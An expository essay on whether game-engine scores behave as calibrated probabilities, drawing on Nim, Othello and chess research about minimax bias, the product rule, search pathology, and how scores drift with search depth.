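A network can do worse than a constant answer because of its training games. The two players take turns, so the eventual winner is to move in about half the positions of any game. A network that finds no pattern in these results learns a value near 0 for every position, and chance determines whether that value is positive or negative. This happened with seven piles. After each of the opening moves that Zhou and Riis list, the network's value was close to 0, which corresponds to a 50% chance. Such forecasts are roughly calibrated to the results of self-play, but they have no resolution.

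The opening position is easy to solve with the formula. The piles contain 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 matches, and in binary all four columns contain an odd number of ones. Reducing the pile of 13 (1101) to 2 (0010) changes every digit in that row, which makes all four columns even and wins. The program searched for more than four million passes without settling on this move or either of the other two that win.

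Zhou and Riis blame *parity*, whether a number is odd or even. Someone who sees half of a chessboard can learn something about who is winning, for example from the pieces there. In Nim, a single hidden pile can change who is winning, so a partial view is almost useless, and a network that learns by gradually improving on partial patterns has no useful ones to start with.

Two control experiments support this explanation. In the first, Zhou and Riis changed the rules so that each player could take matches only from certain piles. The player with more matches then wins by taking one at a time, without having to work out parity, and the same kind of network learned this within ten rounds of training. In the second, they replaced the network with a lookup table for the game with five piles. The table chose the right move about twice as often as the network had, but its values were no better.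 The second experiment is therefore better evidence about learning moves than about learning values.

One of the paper's positions shows the opposite of the tic-tac-toe result, with an accurate value but a very poor choice of move. With piles of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move takes seven matches from the largest pile. The network gave a 97.4% probability to taking eight. Its value for the position after that blunder was −0.99, which is almost exactly right. Even so, the program hardly explored the winning move in four million passes.

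Chess also has some parity problems, mostly in endings where the player who runs out of useful waiting moves loses. Zhou and Riis built such an ending to imitate a small game of Nim. Leela's network gave the highest move probability, 50.4%, to a losing pawn move, but its value estimates were sound. It estimated White's winning chances at 90.3% after the correct move and 18.4% after the losing one.

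### Othello: 2,587 correct predictions

The most impressive record of scores against proven values comes from the solution of Othello. To prove that the game is a draw, one has to show that each player can avoid losing. For the player who is trying to avoid a loss, one good move in each position is enough, but the proof must cover every reply by the opponent. A good guess about which move to rely on saves an enormous amount of work. Takizawa got these guesses from Edax, one of the strongest Othello programs, in three steps:

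1. He listed all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, which arise after ten moves, and had Edax evaluate each for ten seconds. Positions that looked close to a draw got more time.
2. He worked back to the start of the game from these scores. Where a single move was enough, he kept the one that Edax preferred, and elsewhere he kept every legal move. If scores were tied, he chose positions that were more common in a collection of 61,549 recorded games.
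3. This left 2,587 positions, fewer than one in a thousand, each with a hypothesis about its true value. If all the hypotheses were correct, Othello had to be a draw.

He then proved all 2,587 hypotheses correct. This required solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and Edax examined about 1.5 × 10^18 positions in the process.

The 2,587 positions were not a random sample. If they had been, finding no errors would put the error rate below about 0.12% with 95% confidence. Many of the positions were probably lopsided and easy to judge, because a proof has to cover the opponent's terrible replies as well as the good ones. Edax had also spent extra time on the close ones. Its scores predict the difference in discs at the end of the game, so the test shows that a score after a search usually identifies the player who is ahead, but not what probability corresponds to a score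 of +2.

Edax did less well deeper in the game. For positions with 36 empty squares, Takizawa used the program's static evaluation as his working estimate if it was more than ten discs from zero, and otherwise searched two moves ahead. When an estimate turned out to be wrong, his procedure recorded the correct value and looked for other positions that would complete the proof. He does not say how many estimates were wrong.

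Despite this record, Takizawa rejects the idea of skipping the proof wherever the score is large. Much of the calculation went into positions where Edax's score already showed a clear advantage for one side, so a proof that left them out would omit a large part of the work. Some of these positions also took Edax a surprisingly long time to solve. Takizawa suspects that Edax's static evaluation has large systematic errors, especially in positions unlikely to occur in real games.

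If scores above some threshold were wrong only once in a million positions, there could still be about 1,500 errors among 1.5 billion positions. Most would not affect the result, but even one could. Systematic errors are worse than scattered ones because the same mistake can recur across a family of related positions.

It can still be reasonable to be very confident about a position's value without a proof. A score can support that confidence, but it can't prove the value. Human experts had long expected Othello to be a draw, and they were right.

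### From solved positions to unsolved ones

Results from these test positions are hard to extrapolate to chess middlegames, partly because the mixture of wins and draws is different. Among the positions that Sadmine and colleagues tested, the player to move had a true win in 95% of those with queen against rook, but in only 29% of those with rook against rook. Many of the rook endings were probably won only because the test allows positions where the player to move can capture the opponent's rook at once, which seldom occur in real games. A reliability curve for all legal endgames would reflect these proportions, so an engine could fit it well and still be miscalibrated on the endings that people reach.

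Search also works unusually well when there are few pieces. Four hundred passes eliminated nearly all of Leela's mistakes in four-piece positions, because a short search often reaches a mate or a decisive capture. No search from the tenth move of a game comes near the end, so the tiny error rates found in endgames cannot be assumed to hold in the middlegame.

An engine's training may instead make its values better suited to ordinary middlegames than to strange four-piece endings. Both Leela and the tic-tac-toe program were less reliable in unusual positions, and an engine that learns from its own games trains on far more of these middlegames than these endings. Nobody has measured the size of either effect, so it's unclear whether middlegame scores are better or worse calibrated to true values than endgame scores.

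Existing data could close part of the gap. Someone could take eight-piece positions from real games that the partial tables on Lichess cover, score them with an engine that has no tablebases, and draw a reliability curve. Doing the same for five, six and seven pieces would show whether calibration gets better or worse as pieces are added. Applying that trend to a position with 25 pieces would still be a large extrapolation.

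### The starting position of chess

No tablebase is likely to cover the starting position of chess in the foreseeable future. *The future of chess*, an article in the journal of the International Computer Games Association, describes the position's true value as an open question. Strong players have nevertheless agreed for more than a century that moving first gives White an advantage, but not enough to win.

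The Spectator (2022) quotes Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, as writing that experts already conceded that proper play by both sides should lead to a draw. Of the 20 games in his 1886 title match, 75% had a winner, compared with fewer than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. The magazine attributes the drop to modern players making far fewer mistakes. We would expect this trend if the starting position is a draw, because a player could then win only if the opponent made a mistake.

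The best evidence comes from correspondence chess, in which players may use engines. In the 32nd world championship final, played from 2020 to 2022, players had 50 days for every ten moves. According to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, a Chess.com post, 119 of the 136 games were drawn. One player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. Without his games, 116 of the remaining 120 were drawn.

Even some of the decisive results may have little to do with chess. A contributor to the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* noticed that the number of wins in the next final had risen to nine, apparently because one of the players, grandmaster Aleksandr Dronov, had died. The same thread mentions a qualifying event in which all the games had been drawn except one that was still in progress. By November 2025 the correspondence federation was trying out tournaments with unbalanced openings, which engine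 championships already use. One participant in the thread *ICCF tries to value draws* looked forward to an event in which 99% of the games would be decisive.

These games are better evidence than a match between two copies of the same engine. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, Edwards (2023), who won the 32nd final, attributes the draws to the enormous amount of time players spend working with their engines. He rejects the idea that anyone can draw at this level by running Stockfish on a laptop. In one of his examples, the computer recognized that a piece sacrifice was good only after he forced it to analyze the consequences.

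The Chess.com post describes the 116 draws as games without errors and the four decisive games as games with one error each. This description assumes that the starting position is a draw, so it can't be used as evidence that it is one. Even if the assumption is right, a drawn game may contain either no errors or several that cancel out. If the starting position is instead a win for White, every drawn game contains at least one mistake by White.

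The draws are strong evidence against a win that top players would often find, but not against one they would almost never find. Suppose that before looking at the games, someone gives an 80% probability to a draw, 15% to a White win that top players would find at least half the time, and 5% to a White win so deep that they would almost never find it. The 120 games practically eliminate the findable win. We would expect the same results under the other two hypotheses, so their probabilities keep the ratio of 80 to 5. The probability of a draw rises to 80/85, or about 94%, and that of a hidden win rises to about 6%.

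The starting figures are only an illustration, but more draws in similar games would not change the ratio between the probabilities of a draw and a hidden win. With these figures, another thousand draws from players with the same tools would leave the probability of a hidden win at about 6%. Eight-piece endings with wins hundreds of moves long show that chess contains wins that no player or engine would find unaided, although the fifty-move rule turns many of them into draws. The correspondence players also rely on much the same engines, which may miss the same wins. Three networks trained in the same way shared more than 10,000 serious errors about a four-by-four board.

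## What search does to a probability

The score an engine displays is usually a backed-up score, which it computes from the static evaluations of thousands or millions of positions. Even if every evaluation were a calibrated probability, the displayed score might not be, because minimax combines them with a rule that is exact for true values but only sometimes right for estimates.

Suppose White has two moves, each with a 0.5 probability of leading to a won position, counting a draw as not winning. Minimax takes the maximum, 0.5. But White has a win if at least one of the moves wins, and the probability of that depends on how the two outcomes are correlated. If it is Black's turn instead, and each of Black's two moves has a 0.5 probability of leaving White with a won position, White has a win only if both do.

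| Relation between the two moves | White to move: at least one wins | Black to move: both win for White |
|---|---|---|
| They always have the same result | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| They are independent | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Exactly one of them wins | 1 | 0 |

Minimax gives 0.5 in every case. On White's turn, this is the lowest probability consistent with the two estimates, and on Black's turn, it is the highest. Hansson and Mayer call this taking the estimates at *face value* in *Heuristic Search as Evidential Reasoning* (2013, originally 1989).

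Chi and Nau, in *Comparison of the Minimax and Product Back-Up Rules*, show what minimax leaves out when White has two moves:

P(White has a win) = P(the better-looking move wins) + P(only the worse-looking move wins).

Minimax drops the last term, so it turns calibrated estimates into a calibrated score only if the move with the highest estimate wins whenever any move does. Chi and Nau measure departures from this by the *rate of heuristic flaw*, which is the probability that, if we pick two positions at random from the same depth of the tree, the one with the higher estimate is lost and the other is won.

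### The highest estimate tends to be too high

Minimax can also err in the other direction. Suppose White's two moves lead to equally good positions, and the engine's score for each is equally likely to be a pawn too high or a pawn too low, independently of the other. Each score is right on average, but minimax uses the higher of the two. That score is a pawn too low only when both are, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is a pawn too high, so on average it is half a pawn too high.

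This bias can arise even when the probabilities are calibrated. Suppose White's moves either all win or all lose, with equal chances. The engine estimates each move's probability of winning as 0.8 or 0.2, and each estimate independently favors the correct result four times out of five. Individually, the estimates are perfectly calibrated. With two moves, however, only 73% of the positions that minimax scores at 0.8 are wins. With 30 moves, at least one estimate is almost always 0.8, so minimax gives 0.8 to nearly every position, although only half are wins.

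Picking the highest estimate can leave out evidence from the other moves' estimates. If one of two moves gets 0.8 and the other 0.2, and both must have the same true value, the evidence cancels out and the right probability is 0.5. Picking the highest estimate is harmless only if that estimate already accounts for all the others. The estimate is then the right probability that the chosen move wins, but the probability that the position is a win may be higher, because another move might win even if the chosen one doesn't.

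Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, in *Search Versus Knowledge*, measured the bias in the ending of king and rook against king. They took the exact number of moves to mate in each of 28,056 positions, added random errors that were as often too high as too low, and backed up the results by minimax. White chose the smallest number at the bottom of the tree. The backed-up scores made mate look closer than it was at every level of error they tried, and most of the bias appeared as soon as the search began. Black's choices higher up did not remove the bias, because Black was choosing among numbers that were already too low.

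Because of the bias, deeper search did little to bring the scores closer to the true distances, and sometimes took them further away. White nevertheless played better with deeper search, up to a limit, unless the original errors were very large. The bias shifted the scores of all moves by about the same amount, which left their order unchanged, so deeper search still improved the ranking. When Sadikov and colleagues subtracted the average bias, the remaining error fell sharply with depth before levelling off.

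### Multiplying the chances

An alternative to minimax is the *product rule*, which Judea Pearl proposed in the early 1980s and which Kaindl, in *Minimaxing Theory and Practice*, traces back to a program of 1968. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that White has a win after each move, the rule is

- on White's turn: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…
- on Black's turn: P = p₁ × p₂ × …

In the example of Good's dynamic probability, White used this rule to calculate the initial probability of 1/16 for move A. The rule turns calibrated estimates into a calibrated result if the moves are independent given those estimates, so that learning that one move wins would not change the probabilities for the others.

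The product rule can turn ignorance into near-certainty if the moves are not independent. Suppose each side always has two moves, White moves first, Black moves last, and the engine gives every position at the end of its search a probability of 0.5. The product rule then gives White a 44% chance of having a win at a depth of two single moves, 23% at six, and 2% at ten. These figures would be correct if the final positions were independent coin flips, because having the last choice is a great advantage. But in chess, a player who is a rook ahead is still a rook ahead after most continuations, so the positions are far from independent. If they all had the same result, the right answer would be 50% at every depth.

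In *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, Nau (1983) tested the product rule on a game whose final positions are independent. With ten moves left and a search six moves deep, the product rule found the winning move 68.4% of the time and minimax 65.0%. With eight moves left, the figures were 80.2% and 69.8%. But the product rule won only 54% of 3,200 games against minimax at that search depth. Nau's explanation is that finding a good move does not decide a game if the same player is likely to make a mistake later.

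Chi and Nau also compared the rules in real games. In a small version of kalah, a game in which players sow stones around a board, the product rule beat minimax with all four evaluation functions they tried. It won 51.2% of games with the most accurate function, whose rate of heuristic flaw was 7.65%, and 63.4% with the least accurate, whose rate was 13.5%. In Othello experiments by Teague, which they cite, minimax won 82.8% of games with a strong evaluation and 63.1% with a weak one.

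Minimax uses only the order of the scores, so it plays perfectly if the evaluation puts every won position above every lost one. The product rule also depends on the scores' values and may choose wrongly with the same evaluation. Suppose every position scored above 0.5 is a win for White and every position below 0.5 is not. White's first move allows replies that lead to 0.9 and 0.45, and the second allows two replies that both lead to 0.6. The product rule gives 0.405 for the first move and 0.36 for the second, so it chooses the first, which does not win. Minimax compares 0.45 with 0.6 and chooses the second. The product rule fails here because the scores are badly miscalibrated. If every position at 0.6 is a win, its probability should be 1, and with calibrated scores the product rule would also choose the second move.

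Kaindl thought in 1988 that the product rule might be useful in games where minimax does badly, but that for chess it had more conceptual defects than minimax. It also lacked an equivalent of alpha-beta pruning, so a program using it could not search as deeply in the same time. Horacek and Kaindl (2009) set aside the advantage of deep search and analysed trees only two moves deep. In these trees, the product rule tended to make the better decision more often than minimax. Minimax's long success in chess may therefore owe more to how efficiently it searches than to how well it combines estimates.

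### When deeper search makes decisions worse

If a single step of minimax can distort an estimate, many steps might make it useless. In the early 1980s several researchers found games in which a program chooses worse moves as it searches deeper, unless it reaches the end of the game. They called this effect *search pathology*.

A simple model shows how. Each player has two moves at every turn, positions are either won or lost, and the static evaluation misjudges each position independently with probability e. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, work out what one step of search does to this error, from the point of view of the player to move:

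- If both moves win, the search misjudges the position only if it misjudges both moves, with probability e².
- If one move wins, it must misjudge that move and judge the other correctly, with probability e(1 − e).
- If both moves lose, misjudging either is enough, with probability 1 − (1 − e)².

With e = 10%, the three errors are 1%, 9% and 19%, so search reduces the error in won positions but increases it in lost ones. Over several moves, the increase can outweigh the reduction. If every won position has exactly one winning move, repeating the calculation gives an error of about 17% after two moves of search, 27% after four, and between 35% and 38% after six. In the two-valued model that *Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model* (2004) describes, the error approaches 50%, which is no better than choosing at random.

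Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found the effect in a playable game that Pearl had invented for another purpose. Each square of the board is randomly marked as a win for one side or the other. The players take turns cutting the board into equal parts and keeping only one, with one player cutting vertically and the other horizontally. The last remaining square decides the game. The evaluation counts the squares marked for each side. It becomes much more accurate near the end, yet in long enough games deeper search still led to worse choices.

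In his later paper, Nau compared Pearl's game with a version where neighbouring squares tend to have similar values. The table shows how often minimax chose correctly between a winning and a losing move with seven moves left, where choosing at random would be correct 50% of the time.

| Search depth | Pearl's game, 2 choices per turn | Pearl's game, 5 choices per turn | Similar neighbours, 5 choices per turn |
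|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.2% | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 76.9% | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 77.7% | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 79.7% | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 81.1% | 53.8% | 99.8% |

With five choices in Pearl's game, deeper search steadily lost accuracy. Nau proved a theorem for a related class of games that helps to explain this. The theorem applies when the evaluation has some chance of giving any position its highest score, largely regardless of the other positions' scores. With enough choices per turn, the deeper the program searches, the more likely every move is to get that score, which leaves the program no basis for choosing between them.

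Chess programs do not behave like this. Kaindl reports that Ken Thompson had versions of Belle, a champion program of the time, play each other while searching from three to eight single moves ahead. Their ratings rose from 1091 at the shallowest depth to 2320 at the deepest, an average of nearly 250 points for each extra move.

The usual explanation is that neighbouring positions in chess have similar values, as in Nau's modified game. Errors then do less damage because a position's value rarely depends on a single evaluation. Pearl doubted that the similarity was strong enough, since a player can ruin almost any position with a deliberately stupid move. Kaindl answered that a full search consists mostly of stupid moves. Most positions at the bottom of the tree are therefore so good for one side that one more bad move would not change the result.

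Pearl's preferred explanation for why search helps was that traps end some games early. In his model, the evaluation error would have to fall by more than half with each extra move of search to prevent pathology, but the problem disappears if these early endings occur at random points throughout the tree, because the program evaluates them without error. Kaindl objected that finished games usually make up less than 0.1% of a chess program's search tree, and that search helps even when it finds none. He thought it helps mainly because static evaluations are unreliable in the middle of an exchange or an attack, and searching a few moves further shows how it turns out. Scheucher and Kaindl (1989), in *The Reason for the Benefits of Minimax Search*, simulated trees built on this idea and found that they generally behaved like real games.

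The two-valued model may itself cause the pathology. Luštrek (2008) used graded values in *Pathology in heuristic search* and found that a realistic model of the evaluation's errors was enough to remove the pathology. In a two-valued model with a fixed error rate of 10%, a hopeless position is as easy to misjudge as a close one, whereas with graded values an error of half a pawn changes the predicted result only near the boundary between results.

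None of these explanations rules out pathology in every position. Zuckerman and colleagues report that *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) found between 5.5% and 9.2% of positions in the chess endgames it examined to be pathological. They also argue that any game both sides can win must have some such positions, because it must have positions where every move loses.

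Better play from deeper search is also poor evidence that the scores have become better probabilities. Levene and Fenner (2023), in *The phenomenon of decision oscillation*, discuss chess programs that give each position at the bottom of the tree a random number and still play better when they search deeper. Maximisation bias could explain this. The highest of n random numbers between 0 and 1 averages n/(n + 1), which is 0.67 for two moves and 0.97 for thirty, so the search favours positions where its own side has many moves and the opponent has few, which is usually an advantage in chess. The resulting scores can rank moves usefully even though the random numbers contain no information about who is winning.

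### Backing up uncertainty

Minimax and the product rule both reduce each position to one number. Hansson and Mayer proposed treating an evaluation as evidence about the position's true value. Their program estimates from solved problems how often each score occurs with each true result. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities for all the positions in the tree together, subject to the constraints that link each position's value to the values of the positions its moves lead to. Evaluations of positions partway down the tree, which minimax ignores, also count as evidence.

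They tested the program on the Eight Puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame. It moved towards the solution 70% of the time after examining about 175 positions. A single-player version of minimax had to search 25 moves ahead and examine about six million positions to do as well. Even that overstates what the deep search achieved, because a random move from positions so far from the solution is right nearly 69% of the time. The program's table of scores and true distances was built from every position in the puzzle, but with a table estimated from a small sample, the program still needed to examine only about 750 positions to reach 70%. Nobody could build such a table for chess middlegames.

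Baum and Smith (1997), in *A Bayesian-Approach to Relevance in Game Playing*, likewise object to valuing a tree as if its evaluations were exact. Their method passes probability distributions up the tree. Suppose White has two moves that each have a 0.5 chance of winning. Further analysis would leave the first estimate unchanged but change the second to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. If White can do the analysis before choosing, she will play the second move if it turns out to be worth 0.9 and the first otherwise. Her chance of choosing a winning move is then (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.7, compared with 0.5 if she has to choose now.

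The example shows why no single back-up rule suits the whole tree. The minimax value is right if White will learn nothing more before she chooses, but the product rule, which gives 0.75, is right if she will learn whether each move wins and the moves are independent. Players must choose the next move now, but they will have more time to analyse positions deep in the tree before they reach them. Baum therefore concludes in *On Optimal Game Tree Propagation for Imperfect Players* that minimax is approximately correct near the top of the tree and that something closer to the product rule is better near the bottom. His formula, which combines the two rules, did better than either in kalah.

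If the moves are independent, the probability that White has a win is 0.75, regardless of what she will learn. The lower numbers, including 0.7, are forecasts for a player who may overlook the win, not beliefs about the true value.

A Bayesian back-up gives calibrated results if its inputs are calibrated and it correctly models how positions depend on one another. The second condition is hard to meet because different orders of moves often lead to the same position. A program that treats the copies as separate evidence counts the same evaluation twice. In *Propagating Distributions up Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Baum and Smith proved that handling these repetitions exactly is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logical puzzle. Their exact method can take exponential time, so they suggest a fast approximation.

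### Averages

AlphaZero-type programs evaluate a position by averaging the evaluations of the positions searched below it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the paper that introduced AlphaZero, argues that a neural network makes occasional large errors, which minimax would carry to the top of the tree. Such errors tend to cancel when averaged over many positions.

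How well a network's errors cancel when averaged depends on whether they are independent. If the errors are typically 0.2, the average of 100 independent ones is about 0.02. If they have a correlation of 0.5, the average is still about 0.14, and adding more positions hardly reduces it. Errors can be correlated because a network that misevaluates a fortress will probably misevaluate every position in which the fortress still stands.

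An average also measures something different from a minimax value. Suppose a search makes 90 passes through a move worth 0.9 and 10 through a move worth 0.2. The average is 0.83, the right forecast for a player who chooses between the moves at random in those proportions. So if the network's values are calibrated to results, the search's average is roughly calibrated for games in which both sides choose moves within the tree in proportion to the search's visits. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains that AlphaZero chooses the first moves of its training games partly at random, depending on the visit counts, and afterwards plays the most visited move. For most of the game, the average therefore includes moves that the program has examined but will not play.

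The average can be wrong as a probability of a true win even if every value in it is exactly right. Suppose each player has two moves at every turn, and a player who has a win always has exactly one winning move. White can choose between a winning move and a losing move. The table gives the share of positions that are won for White at various distances after each choice.

| Single moves later | After White's winning move | After White's losing move |
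|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 65.6% |

Both columns approach two-thirds. A program that averaged over all continuations would find it harder to tell the moves apart the further it looked. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, used this convergence to prove that averaging search can become pathological even with perfect evaluations, if it explores too evenly. In their simulations with imperfect evaluations, averaging search became pathological at every setting they tried when players had only one good move at a time, and minimax also did badly in those games. When about half of the alternatives were also good, the pathology in averaging search almost vanished.

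They also tried to measure how easily one inferior move can change the likely result of a chess game. In 40–50% of the positions they sampled, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move changed which side had the better score in a deep Stockfish search. This figure probably overstates the risk because it ignores draws. A move that takes the score from +0.05 to −0.05 counts as turning a win into a loss, although both positions are very likely drawn.

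Plaat notes that minimax with a hand-written evaluation does better than basic Monte Carlo tree search in chess, checkers and Othello, while averaging suits Go. Programs can also mix the two. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (2014) describes a program for Breakthrough, a game of racing pieces across a board, that gave the minimax value a weight of 40%. With five seconds per move and a simple evaluation, the program did better than either method alone. The mixture that chooses moves best need not produce calibrated values.

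Real searches avoid the worst effects of averaging all moves equally because their visits concentrate on good moves. As the visits shift toward those moves, the displayed score can drift even if all of the network's evaluations were correct.

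## How a score should change as analysis deepens

A score can change during a search for good reason. For example, it should fall if the engine finds a strong reply that it had overlooked. But if scores reliably rose by 0.30 on average between a short search and a long one, a user could add 0.30 to the short search's score without waiting for the long one. If the scores are probabilities, the expected change must be exactly zero, though individual changes may be large.

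### The martingale property

Suppose a player believes to degree p that White can force a win (W), and is about to analyse the position for ten minutes. The analysis will have exactly one of several results E₁, E₂ and so on, such as "the sacrifice works" or "the sacrifice fails". She gives result Eᵢ the probability qᵢ, and if it occurs, her new probability for W will be pᵢ = P(W | Eᵢ). Before she starts, the average of her possible new probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, equals

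q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … = P(W and E₁) + P(W and E₂) + … = P(W) = p.

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability, and the second uses the fact that exactly one of the results will occur. A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value. I. J. Good set this condition for his dynamic probabilities.

The derivation doesn't need an omniscient player, only one who doesn't yet know the result and whose probabilities are coherent over these few statements.

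Under this property, a rise and a fall can have different probabilities, but the less likely change must be larger. A player at 0.90 may think a routine check has a 90% chance of raising her score to 0.98. She must then expect it to drop to 0.18 in the remaining 10% of cases, since 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.90.

Suppose instead that her probability is 0.60 but she expects it to average 0.70 after the analysis. Whatever makes her expect the rise is information she already has, and it should already have raised her probability. A bookmaker who knows nothing about chess can profit from the gap:

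- Before the analysis, he buys from her, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the position is a win.
- He also sells her, for 70 cents, a contract that will pay her new probability in dollars, whatever it turns out to be.
- After the analysis, he sells the ticket back to her at her new price.

The contract pays exactly what the ticket now costs, so she has lost 10 cents for certain. She can predict this loss from her own two numbers, without solving the position. *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism* (Skyrms, 2006) derives the martingale property from coherence over time, without assuming any particular rule for changing beliefs. The property therefore doesn't require the player to revise her beliefs using conditional probabilities. This matters for engines because a minimax search doesn't use them.

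### Why advantages seem to grow

Chess players learn that an advantage tends to grow, which seems to conflict with the martingale property. Good reconciled the two by pointing out that the expected log-odds can rise while the expected probability stays the same. Under his earlier conjecture that scores are proportional to the log-odds, the expected score can rise too.

In his example, an extra pawn triples the odds. Ignoring draws, a score of +1.00 then means odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. If further analysis is equally likely to raise the probability to 0.90 or lower it to 0.60, the average probability is still 0.75. But a probability of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 and a score of +2.00, while 0.60 means odds of 1.5 to 1 and a score of +0.37, so the average score rises to +1.18.

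This happens because the score scale stretches out the probabilities near 0 and 1, so the effect is stronger for larger advantages. If analysis moves the probability up or down by 0.07 with equal chances, the average score rises by 0.03 from +1.00 but by 0.30 from +2.00. Negative scores fall in the same way, and the average for a level position stays at zero if the changes are symmetrical. Forced wins are an extreme case, because a probability of 1 corresponds to infinite log-odds. An engine has to display some large number instead, and an average of raw scores then depends on which number its developers chose.

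### Won positions and deeper search

Guid (2010) measured how scores change with depth in his doctoral thesis, *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*. He used more than 40,000 positions from World Championship matches, all from after the twelfth move. Two engines, Crafty and Rybka, searched each position to every depth from 2 to 12 single moves, going further where needed to avoid stopping mid-exchange. Guid sorted the positions into six groups, from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White. The table gives the average scores for two of these groups.

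| Search depth | Crafty, White winning | Crafty, White slightly better | Rybka, White winning | Rybka, White slightly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.64 | 0.36 | 2.49 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 2.95 | 0.37 | 2.89 | 0.31 |
| 9 | 3.29 | 0.38 | 3.27 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 3.68 | 0.39 | 3.75 | 0.30 |
| Positions | 6,203 | 18,038 | 2,133 | 22,644 |

As the search deepened, the scores of winning positions rose by more than a pawn, those of losing positions fell, and those of nearly level positions hardly changed. When Guid divided the level positions more finely, the scores of those that Rybka finally placed within about half a pawn of zero had moved towards zero. *Influence of Search Depth on Position Evaluation* (Guid and Bratko, 2017) reports the same rise for won positions and the same fall for lost ones.

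The way Guid grouped the positions could alone have produced these results, even though they look like a large violation of the martingale property. Nobody knows the true values of most of these positions, so he used the engine's own deepest score as an "oracle". He classed a position as "White winning" if its score at depth 12 was at least +2.00. That group therefore excludes a position whose score fell from +2.50 to +1.50 during the search, but includes one whose score rose from +1.50 to +2.50.

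To see how this kind of hindsight affects a perfect reasoner, suppose that half of a large set of positions are wins and that she starts by giving each a 0.5 probability of being a win. She then applies a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. Her probability becomes 0.8 if the test indicates a win and 0.2 if it doesn't, and both numbers are perfectly calibrated. If we look only at the positions that ended at 0.8, her probability rose for every one of them.

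Grouping by the true values would also produce a rise. In the positions that really are wins, the test is right 80% of the time, so her average probability is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If she applies further tests of the same quality, with independent errors, her averages develop like this:

| Tests so far | Positions that are wins | Positions that are not | All positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
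| 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

The first two columns of averages follow the same pattern as Guid's results, although nobody could have predicted whether any revision would be up or down from what the reasoner knew at the time.

The rise is a general fact about calibrated beliefs. Given that the position is a win, result Eᵢ has probability qᵢpᵢ / p by Bayes' rule. The average new probability among wins is therefore the sum of qᵢpᵢ² / p, which works out as

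p + (variance of the new probability) / p.

In the example the variance is 0.3² = 0.09, which gives 0.5 + 0.09 / 0.5 = 0.68. Variance is never negative, so a perfect reasoner's belief in something true never falls on average, and it rises whenever the analysis has any chance of changing that belief.

The steadiness of the rise also fits this explanation. Crafty's average score for winning positions rose by 0.08 to 0.14 with each extra move of search. Fair random walks, which are equally likely to step up or down, also climb at a roughly steady rate if we keep only the ones that finish high.

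Guid's data could show a real bias if someone regrouped the positions, taking all those that an engine scored at, say, +1.00 at depth 3 and averaging their scores at depth 12. They would have to convert the scores into probabilities first, because Good's argument leads us to expect some growth on the pawn scale. Stockfish now defines +1.00 as a 50% chance of winning, so its scores are easier to convert than Crafty's or Rybka's were.

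### Is there an ideal score?

Guid goes further, arguing from the drift that a position cannot have an ideal score on the engine's scale. Chess players and researchers usually assume that such a score exists and that deeper searches come closer to it. If it did exist, a perfect evaluation would give it without any search, and further search would not change it. Ideal scores would therefore obey the minimax rule, so the best move would always leave the score unchanged. An engine with such scores would keep a won position without making progress, as Rybka did with king and rook against king. The scores of successful engines rise instead, so Guid concludes that they are not approximating anything fixed.

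The measured drift does not support this conclusion. The perfect reasoner's probabilities also rise in won positions, and they approach fixed values, 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Guid rejects the true values as the ideal because an engine can't reach checkmate using them alone. But scores can still converge to the true values even if those values are a poor guide for choosing moves.

The minimax step is also doubtful if the score is a forecast. The chance that a player rated 2000 beats an equal opponent from a given position is, in principle, a definite number. It doesn't follow the minimax rule, because it averages over the moves such players choose, including bad ones. An engine could estimate this number more and more accurately and still score an easy win above a difficult one.

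Guid cites disagreement between engines as further evidence. In a position from a 1914 game between Lasker and Capablanca, ten engine versions searching 12 single moves ahead gave scores from −0.35 to +0.20. He also compared the engines' scores with the results of the championship games and found that a given score from Crafty corresponded to a different proportion of wins than the same score from Rybka. Rybka's scores were closer to zero. But the engines could still be measuring the same quantity on different scales, as Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers do.

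Guid is partly right: no position has a fixed score, such as +1.37, regardless of who is playing and how much analysis anyone has done. A degree of belief of 0.8 applies to a position after a certain amount of analysis, and more analysis should eventually replace it.

Guid also argues that engines should not compare scores from different depths, which they routinely do because they search promising moves further. His example is a position from the 1954 match between Botvinnik and Smyslov with two winning moves, a pawn advance and a weaker knight move. When Crafty searched both moves to the same depth, it always scored the pawn advance higher. But it scored the pawn advance at 3.46 at a depth of 12 and the knight move at 3.82 at a depth of 17, so an engine that had searched the two moves to those depths would have chosen the knight move.

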